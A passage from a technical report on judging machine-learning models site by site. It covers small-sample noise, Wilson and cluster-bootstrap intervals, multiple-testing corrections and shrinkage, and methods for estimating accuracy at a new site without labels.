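A site with few cases can have the lowest measured accuracy by chance, and the lowest of many noisy estimates tends to fall below the true value. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) reports that estimates of a model's performance on a subgroup from real test data can by chance be far too high or too low. One remedy is to require a minimum number of cases. Koh and colleagues merged small identity groups in CivilComments until each had at least 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic comments, and Jiang and colleagues averaged only over cameras with at least 50 pictures. Sites below the minimum should still appear in the report, marked as having too few cases to judge, so that readers can see where the model's performance is unknown.

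Li and colleagues' worst-case measure limits the influence of small sites without excluding them. If A's accuracy at site 5 were 50% instead of 40%, its worst-site accuracy would rise by ten points, but its accuracy on the worst 10% of cases would rise by only one point.

Site-averaged accuracy may give rare sites too much weight. In the five-site example, each case at site 5 counts 50 times as much as a case at site 1. That makes sense for someone who will work at one site, but not for someone who wants to minimise the total number of errors. Equal weights can also make a failure at large sites look less serious, as they did for the sepsis model at nine hospitals. Weighting sites by their share of the test set may be no better, since those shares often reflect who collected the data. Koh and colleagues suggest that FMoW may have few African images partly because of biased sampling. Anyone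 who knows how many cases to expect from each site can use those numbers as weights instead.

Site boundaries are partly arbitrary, and moving them changes the scores. If we merge sites 4 and 5, A's worst-site accuracy rises from 40% to 56% and its site-averaged accuracy from 71.0% to 77.8%, even though its predictions are the same. Its accuracy on the worst 10% of cases stays at 68%, but that measure depends on the choice of attributes and the size $\alpha$. Li and colleagues found that accuracy on FMoW varied little between regions or between years, but a lot between combinations of region and year. For warfarin, they suggest setting $\alpha$ at 5%, the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over. Evaluators should make these choices before seeing the results, and preferably draw site boundaries around the units that will decide whether to use the model, such as hospitals.

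A site may also have low accuracy because its cases are hard for any model. The 2021 comparison on patients makes this point about groups whose best achievable scores differ. Training on data from the places or years in question is one way to check. When Koh and colleagues replaced half of the FMoW training images with images from 2013 to 2018, worst-region accuracy on the later test images rose from 32.3% to 48.6%, which means much of the original shortfall was avoidable.

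Any single number still hides the spread, including the weighted average of pooled and worst-case figures that Li and colleagues allow for. In the five-site example, A scores higher than B only if accuracy on the worst 10% of cases gets less than about 18% of the weight. Choosing a weight makes the value judgement explicit, but a reader who would choose a different weight needs the separate figures.

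### A minimal reporting table

For each site, a report should list at least the number of cases, the accuracy with an interval, and the site slope. The table below lists these numbers for the five-site example, assuming ID accuracy of 95% for model A and 85% for model B.

| Site | Cases | Model A (95% interval) | Model B (95% interval) | Site slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 90% (89.1–90.8) | 86% (85.0–86.9) | 0.40 |
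| 2 | 3,000 | 85% (83.7–86.2) | 84% (82.6–85.3) | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1,500 | 80% (77.9–81.9) | 80% (77.9–81.9) | 0.00 |
| 4 | 400 | 60% (55.1–64.7) | 72% (67.4–76.2) | −1.20 |
| 5 | 100 | 40% (30.9–49.8) | 65% (55.3–73.6) | −2.50 |
| Pooled | 10,000 | 85.3% (84.6–86.0) | 83.7% (83.0–84.4) | 0.16 |

The intervals use Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions, which assumes that cases are independent. Photographs from the same burst or scans of the same patient are not independent, so their intervals should be wider.

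The slopes here come from only two models, so they restate the differences in accuracy. A real report should estimate them from many models and give an interval for each. Someone testing a single model can leave out the slope column. If there are hundreds of cameras or reviewers, the report can plot the sites in order of accuracy and put the full table in a data file.

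## How can a real failure at one site be told from small-sample noise?

The intervals in the five-site table assume that cases are independent and don't correct for people's tendency to focus on the lowest-scoring site. Both simplifications make noise look more like a real failure.

### The interval for one site

If a model gets a share $a$ of $n$ independent cases right, its accuracy has a standard error of $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. For 50 cases at 80% accuracy, that is 5.7 percentage points. The simplest 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 68.9% to 91.1%. This interval is unreliable for small samples and accuracies near 100%. For example, a model that gets 10 out of 10 right has a standard error of zero, so its interval has no width.

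Wilson's interval calculates the standard error from each possible true accuracy $p$ instead of from the observed accuracy. It contains every $p$ for which the observed accuracy lies within $z=1.96$ standard errors, which gives

$$\frac{a+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}} .$$

For 40 right out of 50, the interval is 67.0% to 88.8%. For 10 out of 10, it is 72% to 100%.

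The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. For a model that got 40 out of 50 right, it runs from 66.3% to 90.0%. The lower limit is the true accuracy at which the model would have a 2.5% chance of getting at least 40 right, and the upper limit is the true accuracy at which it would have a 2.5% chance of getting at most 40 right. This method covers the true accuracy at least 95% of the time, so the interval tends to be slightly too wide. The Wilson interval covers it about 95% of the time on average but can fall short for some true accuracies. For most reports, the difference between the two is too small to matter.

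The $n$ in these formulas counts only the cases that the measure uses. If a hospital tests a model on 1,000 patients and 20 of them are ill, its sensitivity estimate rests on 20 cases. Subgroups also shrink quickly when evaluators combine characteristics. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients that includes 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and only 6 Hispanic women over 80.

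### The lowest score among many sites

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% at each of 48 cameras, and we test it on 50 independent pictures from each. We would still expect the lowest observed accuracy to be about 67%, and there is a 95% chance that at least one camera scores 70% or lower. With 500 pictures per camera, the expected minimum is about 76%.

An ordinary confidence interval doesn't correct for choosing the worst site after seeing the scores. If a camera with a true accuracy of 80% scores lowest by chance, with 33 out of 50 right, its Wilson interval is 52% to 78%, which excludes the true value. Miller and colleagues used this kind of interval for worst-region accuracy on FMoW and described it as a heuristic. The lack of correction makes little difference there, because the worst region, Africa, has about 2,600 test images and a standard error of about one point, while its accuracy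 is some twenty points below the average.

When sites differ in size, the lowest score often comes from one of the smallest. A model with a true accuracy of 80% has a 6% chance of getting at most two out of five pictures right, so among dozens of sites with five pictures each, at least one is likely to score 40% or lower. Jiang and colleagues call raw worst-location accuracy on iWildCam "extremely brittle" for this reason.

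One approach is to use half of each site's independent cases to find the worst site, then measure accuracy at that site on its other half. The search doesn't bias this second estimate, but the standard error is larger because the estimate uses only half of the site's cases.

### Bursts, slides and effective sample size

If a model recognises the animal in one picture of a burst, it will probably recognise it in the others, so ten such pictures may tell us little more than one. For bursts of $m$ pictures, the variance of the measured accuracy exceeds that of independent pictures by a factor called the design effect,

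$$1+(m-1)\rho ,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the model being right on one picture and being right on another from the same burst. Dividing the number of pictures by the design effect gives the effective sample size. For 900 pictures in bursts of 10 with a correlation of 0.8, the design effect is 8.2 and the effective sample size is about 110. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is then 3.8 points instead of 1.3.

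Even a weak correlation within clusters can greatly reduce the effective sample size when the clusters are large. The 85,054 patches from Camelyon17's unseen hospital come from only ten slides. If each slide supplied the same number of patches and the within-slide correlation were 0.1, the effective sample size would be about 100. Taking more patches from the same slides would barely increase it.

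Miller and colleagues suspected that such correlations contribute to the scatter on Camelyon17, and tested this with a simulation. They reduced CIFAR-10 and its rebuilt version, CIFAR-10.2, to two classes, airplanes and cats. They then kept only some of the test images in each class and added randomly altered copies until each test set had 10,000 images. The linear trend between the two datasets largely disappeared with one or two originals per class, but was much clearer with 100 or 500. The paper reports R² values of 0.94 and 0.66 but doesn't state which numbers of originals produced them.

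A confidence interval that treated the 10,000 images as independent would have extended at most one percentage point either way, so the scatter would have looked like real differences between models. Near-duplicates in the training set reduced R² much less; it was still 0.89 with only two original training images per class.

The simulation shows that a repetitive test set can hide a trend, but it doesn't show that this happened on Camelyon17. Varying the colours of the training images raised R² there from 0.40 to 0.77 without any change to the test patches, so differences in staining probably matter too.

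### Resampling whole clusters

A cluster bootstrap gives an interval without requiring an estimate of $\rho$:

1. Divide the test cases into clusters, such as bursts, slides or cameras.
2. Draw clusters at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data. Keep all the cases in each one.
3. Calculate accuracy on the resampled data.
4. Repeat this about 1,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results.

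Fergus (2026), in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, used this method to compare four wildlife models on pictures from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi. He drew 1,000 resamples of 5,632 clusters, which were camera sites in Kenya and Malawi and image sequences in Namibia. The table compares his intervals for species accuracy on 27,678 pictures with intervals calculated as if the pictures were independent. The last column is the squared ratio of the two widths.

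| Model | Accuracy | Cluster interval | Interval if independent | Implied design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFaune-SSA, trained on African species | 90.1% | ±0.7 points | ±0.4 points | 4 |
| YOLOv10x, trained on the same regional data | 55.6% | ±1.8 points | ±0.6 points | 9 |
| YOLO26x, trained on the same regional data | 54.7% | ±1.9 points | ±0.6 points | 10 |
| SpeciesNet, trained on species worldwide | 53.0% | ±2.7 points | ±0.6 points | 21 |

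The same pictures have an effective sample size of about 7,000 for DeepFaune-SSA but only about 1,300 for SpeciesNet. The design effect therefore depends on the model as well as the test set. SpeciesNet did especially badly in Malawi and on species such as roan antelope and aardvark, so its errors probably cluster at the cameras that photograph those species.

Fergus resampled sequences in Namibia because that dataset doesn't identify its cameras. For DeepFaune-SSA, the Namibian interval is about 1.3 times as wide as it would be for independent pictures, compared with 1.7 times in Kenya and 2.5 times in Malawi. Sequences from the same camera share a background, so the Namibian interval is probably too narrow.

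Which clusters to resample depends on the question. We should resample bursts or days to judge one camera, and whole cameras to predict accuracy at new ones. Bootstrapping is unreliable with very few clusters, such as ten slides. It also suits accuracy better than macro F1. Miller and colleagues decided against bootstrapping macro F1 on iWildCam because some resamples leave out rare species, which biases the score.

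### Do the sites differ by more than chance?

Before looking for bad sites, we can test whether accuracy varies between sites at all. If $\bar a$ is the pooled accuracy and site $s$ has accuracy $a_s$ on $n_s$ cases, the standard statistic is

$$X^2=\sum_s\frac{n_s(a_s-\bar a)^2}{\bar a(1-\bar a)} .$$

If the true accuracies of $S$ sites are equal, $X^2$ averages about $S-1$. For 48 cameras, the average is about 47, and $X^2$ would exceed 64 by chance only 5% of the time.

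Suppose each camera has 50 independent pictures, pooled accuracy is 80%, and the observed accuracies have a standard deviation of 9.8 points. Then $X^2$ is about 141, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain the spread. Chance contributes a standard deviation of 5.7 points, and variances add, so we can estimate the standard deviation of the true accuracies as $\sqrt{9.8^2-5.7^2}\approx 8$ points.

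If accuracy across the Amazon reviewers in WILDS is roughly bell-shaped, the 10th percentile implies a standard deviation of about 14 points, whereas chance alone would produce 5.

When cases are clustered, we first have to divide $X^2$ by the design effect. If the 50 pictures at each camera came in bursts of 10 with a correlation of 0.8, the statistic would fall from 141 to 17. Chance alone would then produce a standard deviation of 16 points across cameras, so the observed 9.8 would not be evidence that the cameras differ.

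### Which sites differ?

A significant $X^2$ doesn't identify the bad sites, and testing every site separately makes false alarms likely. With 50 independent pictures and a true accuracy of 80%, a camera has a 3% chance of scoring 68% or lower. If all 48 cameras have a true accuracy of 80%, the chance that at least one scores this low is 78%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With 48 cameras and an overall rate of 5%, we would test each camera at a threshold of about 0.1% and flag only those scoring 60% or lower. The chance of any false alarm drops from 78% to 4%. But the correction makes real failures harder to detect. The chance of flagging a camera with a true accuracy of 65% falls from 72% to 27%.

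The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged sites, usually to 5% or 10%. We sort the sites by p-value, find the largest rank $i$ at which the p-value is no more than $i/S$ times the chosen rate, and flag all sites up to that rank. With 48 sites, a rate of 10%, and 0.0005, 0.003, 0.006 and 0.03 as the four smallest p-values, we would flag the first three sites. Bonferroni at 5% would flag only the first. The looser rule makes sense if someone will check each flagged site before acting.

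### Shrinking noisy estimates

Shrinkage moves each site's estimate towards a common value, and moves the noisiest estimates furthest. If the true accuracies have variance $\tau^2$ and site $s$ has sampling variance $\sigma_s^2$, the shrunk estimate is

$$B_s a_s+(1-B_s)\bar a,\qquad B_s=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_s^2} .$$

In the 48-camera example, where the mean is 80% and the true standard deviation is 8 points, a camera's estimate depends heavily on how many pictures it has.

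| Independent pictures | Observed accuracy | Weight on the camera's own result | Shrunk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60% | 0.98 | 60.5% |
| 50 | 60% | 0.67 | 66.7% |
| 10 | 60% | 0.29 | 74.3% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.29 | 68.6% |

This biases the estimates, but the reduction in variance outweighs the bias. For cameras with 50 pictures each, the typical error falls from 5.7 points to about 4.6.

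Shrinking every site's estimate towards a single common mean ignores what we know about the sites. If cameras that work mainly at night average 70% accuracy, it is better to shrink a night camera's estimate towards 70%. Herlihy and colleagues generalise this with a regression that predicts a group's performance from characteristics such as age and sex, and from combinations of them. The regression includes enough combinations to reproduce every group's raw result exactly, but a penalty on the coefficients pulls the estimates towards a constant unless the data support a difference.

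Herlihy and colleagues tested the method on the diabetes patients, on speech recognition and on partly simulated data. It was considerably more accurate than estimates made separately for each group, especially for small groups. The diabetes test set has 32 combinations of sex, age and ethnicity, and nearly half of them contain fewer than 25 patients. They also checked how well regressions that include different characteristics fit, which helps to show whether a gap between groups has a harmless explanation.

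*Model-based metrics* (Miller, Gatys and colleagues, 2021, a different team from that of *Accuracy on the Line*) fits a model of medical scores to all the data at once, describing how the scores of ill and healthy people vary with group and other characteristics. It then simulates many scores for each group and calculates AUROC, false-positive rate or positive predictive value from them. Data from similar groups can therefore help estimate the shape of the score distribution in a group with few ill patients.

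This only works if the description fits. Miller, Gatys and colleagues test it on data left out of the fit, comparing it with a simple smoothed curve of each group's own scores. If the curve predicts those data clearly better, they revise the description. If no version passes, they recommend going back to the plain group estimates. In a simulated heart-disease task and on real hospital readmissions, their estimates for small groups were consistently more accurate than the plain ones. The method needs a numerical score, so it can't directly evaluate the word error rate of a speech recogniser. Herlihy and colleagues report that their own regression was more accurate than Miller and Gatys's method.

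Khodak and colleagues developed *SureMap* (2024) to choose the amount of shrinkage automatically. It relies on Stein's unbiased risk estimate (SURE), which estimates the squared error of a shrinkage rule without knowing the true values. With a single weight $B$ and a fixed common mean, the estimate is

$$\sum_s\Big[(1-B)^2(a_s-\bar a)^2+(2B-1)\sigma_s^2\Big] .$$

In the example with 50 pictures per camera, the average squared error per camera is 32 squared points with no shrinkage ($B=1$), 64 with complete shrinkage ($B=0$), and 21 at the best weight ($B=2/3$). SureMap uses the same principle to tune a more flexible model of how groups are related.

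On data from one user, SureMap always did about as well as strong earlier methods and sometimes much better. When it combined evaluations from several users, its estimates became more accurate in every setting tested, even with just one other user. This could help a supplier whose model runs at many hospitals, since the model may have the same weakness at all of them on a group that is tiny at each. But the tests covered speech recognition and tabular data, not hospitals or cameras.

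*Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* adds synthetic test cases to small groups instead. On census data, this gave much more accurate results for combinations of characteristics than the real test cases alone, and the groups it identified as weak matched the reference results. The risk is similar to that of shrinkage, because a generator trained on few real cases from a group must rely on patterns from other groups.

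### Checking again on later data

The most convincing check is to test a suspicious site on new cases. We have already chosen the site, so we run only one test and don't need to correct for the other 47 sites. If the site's true accuracy is 65% and the average is 80%, testing 100 new independent pictures gives a 94% chance of detecting the shortfall at the 5% level, compared with 72% for 50 pictures.

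A camera's score can improve on a second test even if nobody fixed the problem. In the shrinkage example, a camera that scored 60% on 50 pictures has an expected accuracy of about 67%. If it scores 67% after engineers retrain the model, that is what we would expect if retraining had done nothing.

The new cases should also come from conditions like those in which the failure appeared. If a camera fails only when there is snow on the ground, a test in July would make a real winter failure look like noise.

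### Noise in trends

A weak correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy at a small site isn't evidence that the site diverges from the others. Measurement noise reduces correlations, a problem called attenuation. If the noise on the two axes is independent, then

$$r_{\text{observed}}\approx r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{ID}}\,R_{\text{site}}},\qquad R=\frac{\text{true variance across models}}{\text{true variance}+\text{noise variance}} .$$

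Suppose the true correlation is 0.9, ID accuracy has almost no noise, and the models' true accuracies at a camera have a standard deviation of 5 points. If the noise were independent for each model, the expected correlation would be about 0.87 with 1,000 pictures, 0.60 with 50 and 0.33 with 10, even though the true correlation is the same in all three cases.

Small-sample noise affects the slope less than the correlation. Noise in site accuracy makes the slope less certain but doesn't bias it. Noise in ID accuracy does bias the slope towards zero, but ID test sets are usually large enough to keep this bias small. A site's slope, reported with an uncertainty interval, is therefore better evidence of divergence than a correlation.

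However, the models' errors aren't independent, because every model is tested on the same pictures. If a camera happened to take most of its test pictures in fog, all the models will score too low. If their scores all drop by the same amount, the line moves down, but its slope and the correlation stay the same. The expected correlation of 0.60 for 50 pictures is therefore too low if the models share much of their noise. If 60% of the noise variance is shared, the expected correlation is about 0.73.

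Testing more models on the same few pictures doesn't make up for having so few. A hundred models tested on the same 50 pictures don't provide 5,000 independent results, and if those pictures are unusually hard, the models' average accuracy will still underestimate their accuracy at the site.

A small sample can also distort a site's slope, which is the average of the slopes for its individual pictures. Better models get some pictures wrong more often than worse models do, like the Dalmatian with the football. If a site happens to have several such pictures, its slope will look too low however many models we test.

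Suppose picture slopes average 0.7 at every camera, with a standard deviation of 1.5. With 50 independent pictures, the standard error of a camera's average slope is about 0.2, so a negative average would be very unusual. If the 50 pictures came in bursts of 10 and the slopes within a burst had a correlation of 0.8, the standard error would be about 0.6, and about one camera in eight would have a negative average by chance.

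The usual standard error from a regression across models leaves out the noise from sampling pictures, because it treats the models as the sample and the pictures as fixed. To include that noise, we can resample bursts of pictures, keep all the models, and recalculate the slope each time. If the models are a small or arbitrary selection, we should resample families of models as well. We can then test whether the slopes vary between sites by more than their standard errors would explain, and apply the same corrections and shrinkage as for accuracy.

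### When caution hides a real failure

Suppose a camera has only ten independent pictures and the model gets four of them right. If its true accuracy were 80%, it would get four or fewer right 0.6% of the time. That is too often to pass the Bonferroni threshold for 48 cameras, so we wouldn't flag the camera. A 50-picture minimum would exclude the camera from the comparison, and shrinkage would raise its estimated accuracy from 40% to 68.6%.

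If the model's true accuracy there is 40%, each of these precautions has hidden a serious failure. Even the interval around the shrunk estimate, roughly 55% to 82%, excludes 40%. The shrinkage here is based on a bell curve of true accuracies with a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 8 points, which makes a camera at 40% almost impossible. A distribution that allows for occasional extreme sites would shrink such a result less, but we can't learn much about rare failures from a handful of sites.

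Small sites may also differ from large ones in ways that affect a model's accuracy. A rural hospital may have older equipment as well as fewer patients, and a camera in an unusual habitat may photograph few animals. Excluding small sites can make a model look more consistent than it is. Herlihy and colleagues describe merging them into an "other" category as common practice, but this can average a failing group with one where the model works well.

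It is therefore best to list the raw counts and intervals for every site next to any shrunk estimates. For the camera with four out of ten right, the Wilson interval is 17% to 69%, which is wide but still well below the average of 80%. If the camera's true accuracy is 40%, twenty more independent pictures would give a 98% chance of detecting that it is below average. Labelling them takes little work compared with the harm of leaving a failing model in place, so it can be worth checking a site more closely long before there is enough evidence to say that the model fails there.

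## Can accuracy at a new site be estimated without labels?

A hospital considering an X-ray model has thousands of its own X-rays but seldom a confirmed diagnosis for each one. A wildlife team collects photographs faster than it can identify the animals in them. Both want to know how accurate a model is at their own site before relying on it. Several methods estimate this from unlabelled images, but each assumes something about how the new site differs from the data the model was developed on, and unlabelled images aren't enough to confirm that assumption.

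### The same images can have different labels

Suppose a model predicts pneumonia whenever an X-ray shows a shadow on the lung. At the old hospital, half of the patients had pneumonia. Shadows appeared on the X-rays of 90% of these patients and 30% of the others, so 60% of all X-rays showed a shadow and the model's accuracy was 80%. At the new hospital, only 36% of X-rays show a shadow. This drop has at least two possible explanations.

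One possibility is covariate shift, in which the mix of images changes but the chance of pneumonia for each kind of image does not. Then 75% of patients with a shadow still have pneumonia and 87.5% of those without one still don't, so accuracy is 0.36 × 75% + 0.64 × 87.5% = 83%.

Pneumonia may instead look the same as before but be rarer, which is called label shift. If only 10% of patients have it, 36% of X-rays will again show a shadow, but accuracy will be 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 70% = 72%.

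The X-rays are the same in both cases, so no analysis of the images alone can show whether accuracy is 83% or 72%. If there were no limit on how the meaning of a shadow could change, accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, without assumptions about the model, its accuracy at the new site is identifiable only if the familiar data, the new images and the assumed type of shift together determine the probability of each label given the image. Collecting more images doesn't help because, as *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains, they describe the inputs more precisely but can't show which labelling produced them.

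It is sometimes plausible to assume that the data have changed but the labels have not. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) gives the example of ageing hardware, which changes the data without necessarily changing the labels. A worn camera sensor makes a photo of a deer blurrier, but the correct label is still "deer".

### Importance weighting

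Importance weighting estimates accuracy at the new site by reweighting labelled cases from the old one. Under covariate shift, each labelled case $x_i$ gets the weight $w(x_i)=p_{\text{new}}(x_i)/p_{\text{old}}(x_i)$, which is how much more common that kind of image is at the new site. With $c_i=1$ if the model got case $i$ right and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,c_i .$$

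In the X-ray example, images with a shadow get a weight of 0.36/0.60 = 0.6 and the others get 0.64/0.40 = 1.6, which gives an estimated accuracy of 83%. Under label shift, patients are weighted by diagnosis instead, at 0.2 for pneumonia and 1.8 for no pneumonia, which gives 72%. Each estimate is exactly right if its own assumption holds, but 11 points off if the other one does.

The method also requires that every kind of image at the new site appear in the old data, which is doubtful for a camera in a new habitat. Photographs vary in too many ways to estimate $w$ directly, so the version Garg and colleagues tested weights cases by the model's confidence.

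*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) covers some cases where both the inputs and the prevalence change, and reports errors up to 66% lower than with standard approaches. But most research on estimating performance makes strong assumptions about where the change comes from, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026).

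### Using the model's confidence

A classifier gives each class a probability, and its confidence is the probability of the class it chooses. If a model is calibrated, it is right on 80% of the cases in which its confidence is 80%, so its average confidence equals its accuracy. This makes average confidence the simplest label-free estimate of accuracy. But neural networks are usually overconfident, and a correction made on familiar data may not hold elsewhere.

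In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) proposed using the difference of confidences, which is the drop in the model's average confidence from familiar data to the new site. One version subtracts this drop from the model's accuracy on familiar data, which assumes that the model is equally overconfident on both. Another uses labeled data from other shifted datasets to fit a regression that estimates how far accuracy falls for a given drop in confidence. Guillory and colleagues report that this reduced the error in estimating accuracy by 46% on several difficult variants of ImageNet.

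Garg and colleagues use a threshold instead. Their method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), takes labelled familiar data and unlabelled images from the new site:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on the familiar data.
2. Find the confidence threshold for which the share of familiar cases above it equals that accuracy.
3. Use the share of new images above the same threshold as the estimate of accuracy at the new site.

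In a small invented example, the model got eight of the ten familiar cases right, so any threshold between 0.65 and 0.72 works. We choose 0.70.

| | Confidence in ten cases | Mean | Above 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar hospital | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.72, 0.65, 0.55 | 0.83 | 8 |
| New hospital | 0.98, 0.94, 0.91, 0.83, 0.76, 0.71, 0.68, 0.62, 0.58, 0.51 | 0.75 | 6 |

ATC estimates 60% accuracy at the new hospital, average confidence gives 75%, and the difference of confidences gives 72% (80% minus 8 percentage points). We can't tell which estimate is closest without labels.

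ATC assumes that at the new site, too, the share of cases above the threshold equals the share that the model gets right. The individual cases don't have to match, so the eight familiar cases above the threshold can differ from the eight that the model got right. Garg and colleagues show that the assumption holds in a toy model with one reliable feature and one spurious feature, no matter how much the spurious correlation weakens. But if the reliable feature covers a narrower range at the new site, ATC overestimates accuracy.

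### Agreement on the line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use several networks at once. Two networks agree on an image if they give the same answer, right or wrong, so measuring agreement takes no labels. Baek and colleagues found that when ID and OOD accuracy follow a line across networks, ID and OOD agreement follow almost the same line across pairs of networks. Their simpler algorithm, ALine-S, has four steps:

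1. Measure the accuracy of each network on labelled familiar data.
2. For each pair of networks, measure agreement on the familiar data and on the new images.
3. Apply the probit transform and fit a line through the pairs.
4. If the pairs lie close to the line, use its slope and intercept to convert each network's ID accuracy into an estimate for the new site.

A refinement, ALine-D, also uses how often each network agrees with the others on the new images. Let $x_i$ and $z_i$ be the probits of network $i$'s ID and OOD accuracy, $h_{ij}$ and $g_{ij}$ the probits of a pair's ID and OOD agreement, and $a$ the slope of the agreement line. If accuracy follows the same line, then

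$$\frac{z_i+z_j}{2}\approx g_{ij}+a\left(\frac{x_i+x_j}{2}-h_{ij}\right).$$

Only the $z$ values are unknown. With three or more networks there are enough pairs to solve for them by least squares.

On FMoW, the accuracy and agreement lines have nearly the same slope (0.952 and 0.954), with intercepts of −0.163 and −0.121. For a network with 60% ID accuracy, the accuracy line gives 53.1% accuracy on the later images and the agreement line gives 54.8%, which is 1.7 points too high.

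A poor linear fit for agreement is a sign that the accuracy estimates may be unreliable, a warning the confidence methods don't provide. On iWildCam and Camelyon17, where accuracy doesn't follow a tight line, agreement doesn't either (R² of 0.42 and 0.23). But a close fit doesn't guarantee that the two lines coincide. On CIFAR-10.2, both had an R² above 0.99, yet their slopes differed significantly and the estimates were off by 3.9 points on average. The match also appears to be specific to neural networks, since Baek and colleagues didn't find it for random forests or other classical methods.

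The networks' mistakes must also differ enough. In *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, Saxena and colleagues (2024) studied foundation models, which are large networks that developers train on broad data and then adapt to a task. Adapted copies of one foundation model often make the same errors on new data, so they agree too much. Starting each copy's last layer from different random values solved this, while shuffling the training data or giving each copy a different part of it did not. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the random starting values reduced the average error in estimated accuracy from about 36% of the true accuracy to 15%.

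### How large are the errors on real sites?

Baek and colleagues compared the methods on three datasets from WILDS. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points.

| Method | FMoW | iWildCam | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 2.9 | 4.5 | 13.3 |
| Difference of confidences | 2.6 | 5.0 | 13.6 |
| ATC | 1.5 | 12.1 | 11.9 |
| Agreement, used directly as the estimate | 9.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 |
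| ALine-S | 1.4 | 6.0 | 8.3 |
| ALine-D | 1.3 | 5.0 | 5.5 |

The paper claims that ALine-D beats the other methods even where accuracy isn't on the line, but average confidence was slightly better on iWildCam. The estimation errors also depend on the networks tested. On FMoW, Garg and colleagues measured an average error of 2.7 points for ATC and 12.8 for average confidence, which is more than four times the table's figure for average confidence.

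For the adapted foundation models, estimation errors were larger on iWildCam, averaging 22% of the true accuracy for ALine-D and 37% for ATC. For a model with 60% accuracy, those errors would be 13 and 22 points. Saxena and colleagues conclude that ATC is generally better where agreement fits a line poorly, but iWildCam is an exception. On Camelyon17, ATC and ALine-S did equally well, with errors of about 6% of the true accuracy.

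These errors are averages over models. Only the Camelyon17 column describes a single site, and most methods have their largest errors there. The other two columns pool all regions or cameras, so overestimates at some sites can cancel underestimates at others. For the FMoW baseline, even a perfect estimate for the pool would have been 21 points too high for Africa.

Running these methods separately on each site's images is therefore better. This might work for Africa, since accuracy in the worst FMoW region closely follows its own linear trend, but an average error of 1.3 points on the pooled images isn't evidence that it would.

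ATC also estimates accuracy less well on subpopulations that were absent from training. Garg and colleagues tested it on broad ImageNet categories, such as "dog", using either the kinds of animal or object seen in training or new ones. With new kinds, its average error rose from 4.2 to 11.4 points on a set of living things and from 10.3 to 18.3 on a set of objects. A hospital presents a similar problem if its patients have a form of a disease that was not in the training data.

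### Changed prevalence, confident errors and newer methods

All the confidence methods can miss a change in prevalence. Suppose a model correctly classifies 95% of healthy patients and 50% of ill ones, and its average confidence is 90.5% in each group. At a hospital where 10% of patients are ill, its accuracy is also 90.5%, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. At a hospital where 40% are ill, its accuracy is 77%, but its average confidence is still 90.5%.

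Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) address this kind of error with a tool called MOVAL, described in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*. Earlier methods apply the same correction to every class, which can leave confidence too high for common classes and too low for rare ones. MOVAL corrects each class separately and combines several measures of confidence. It can also estimate sensitivity, precision and AUROC, which matter more than accuracy when few patients are ill. The researchers tested it on six tasks and 6,572 test settings, including medical images. Compared with the best earlier methods, it reduced estimation error by 43% on real-world classification and by over 50% on segmentation (outlining a structure in an image). They focus on shifts caused by how images were acquired, such as a different scanner, so the results may not apply to hospitals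 with different patients or labelling practices.

According to *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), average confidence overestimates accuracy because of changes in how often a model predicts each class. The paper proposes correcting for this by comparing the model's outputs with the mix of classes in the training data. That may suit a radar whose surroundings change, but the training mix is the wrong reference for a hospital that has a higher proportion of ill patients than the training data.

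Confident errors are harder to correct because every confidence method treats them as likely to be right. In the Japanese wildlife study, the simple classifier's confident predictions were wrong much more often in Wakayama than in the other two regions, so an accuracy estimate based on confidence would have been too high there.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, estimate a model's accuracy by combining its predictions with those of a foundation model and measuring how closely the original predictions match the combined ones. They report consistent and substantial improvements over earlier methods. But the foundation model can only help detect mistakes it doesn't share, and it may perform poorly on rare species or unusual scans.

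Some recent work addresses an easier problem. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranks six chest X-ray models without labels when the hospital changes. In three such changes, the rank correlation with the true order reached 0.943, which means that only two neighbouring models of the six had swapped places. A hospital could use this ranking to choose a model, but the best of six may still not be good enough, and the paper describes estimating performance on unlabelled data as an open problem. *Suitability Filter* (2025) tests whether accuracy on a user's data stays within a chosen margin of accuracy on labelled test data. The yes-or-no result is useful, but it depends on the same kind of assumptions.

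Accuracy estimates can also be far off for newer models. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) found that both ATC and agreement-based estimates were far too high on some real datasets of linked items.

### Sites where better models do worse

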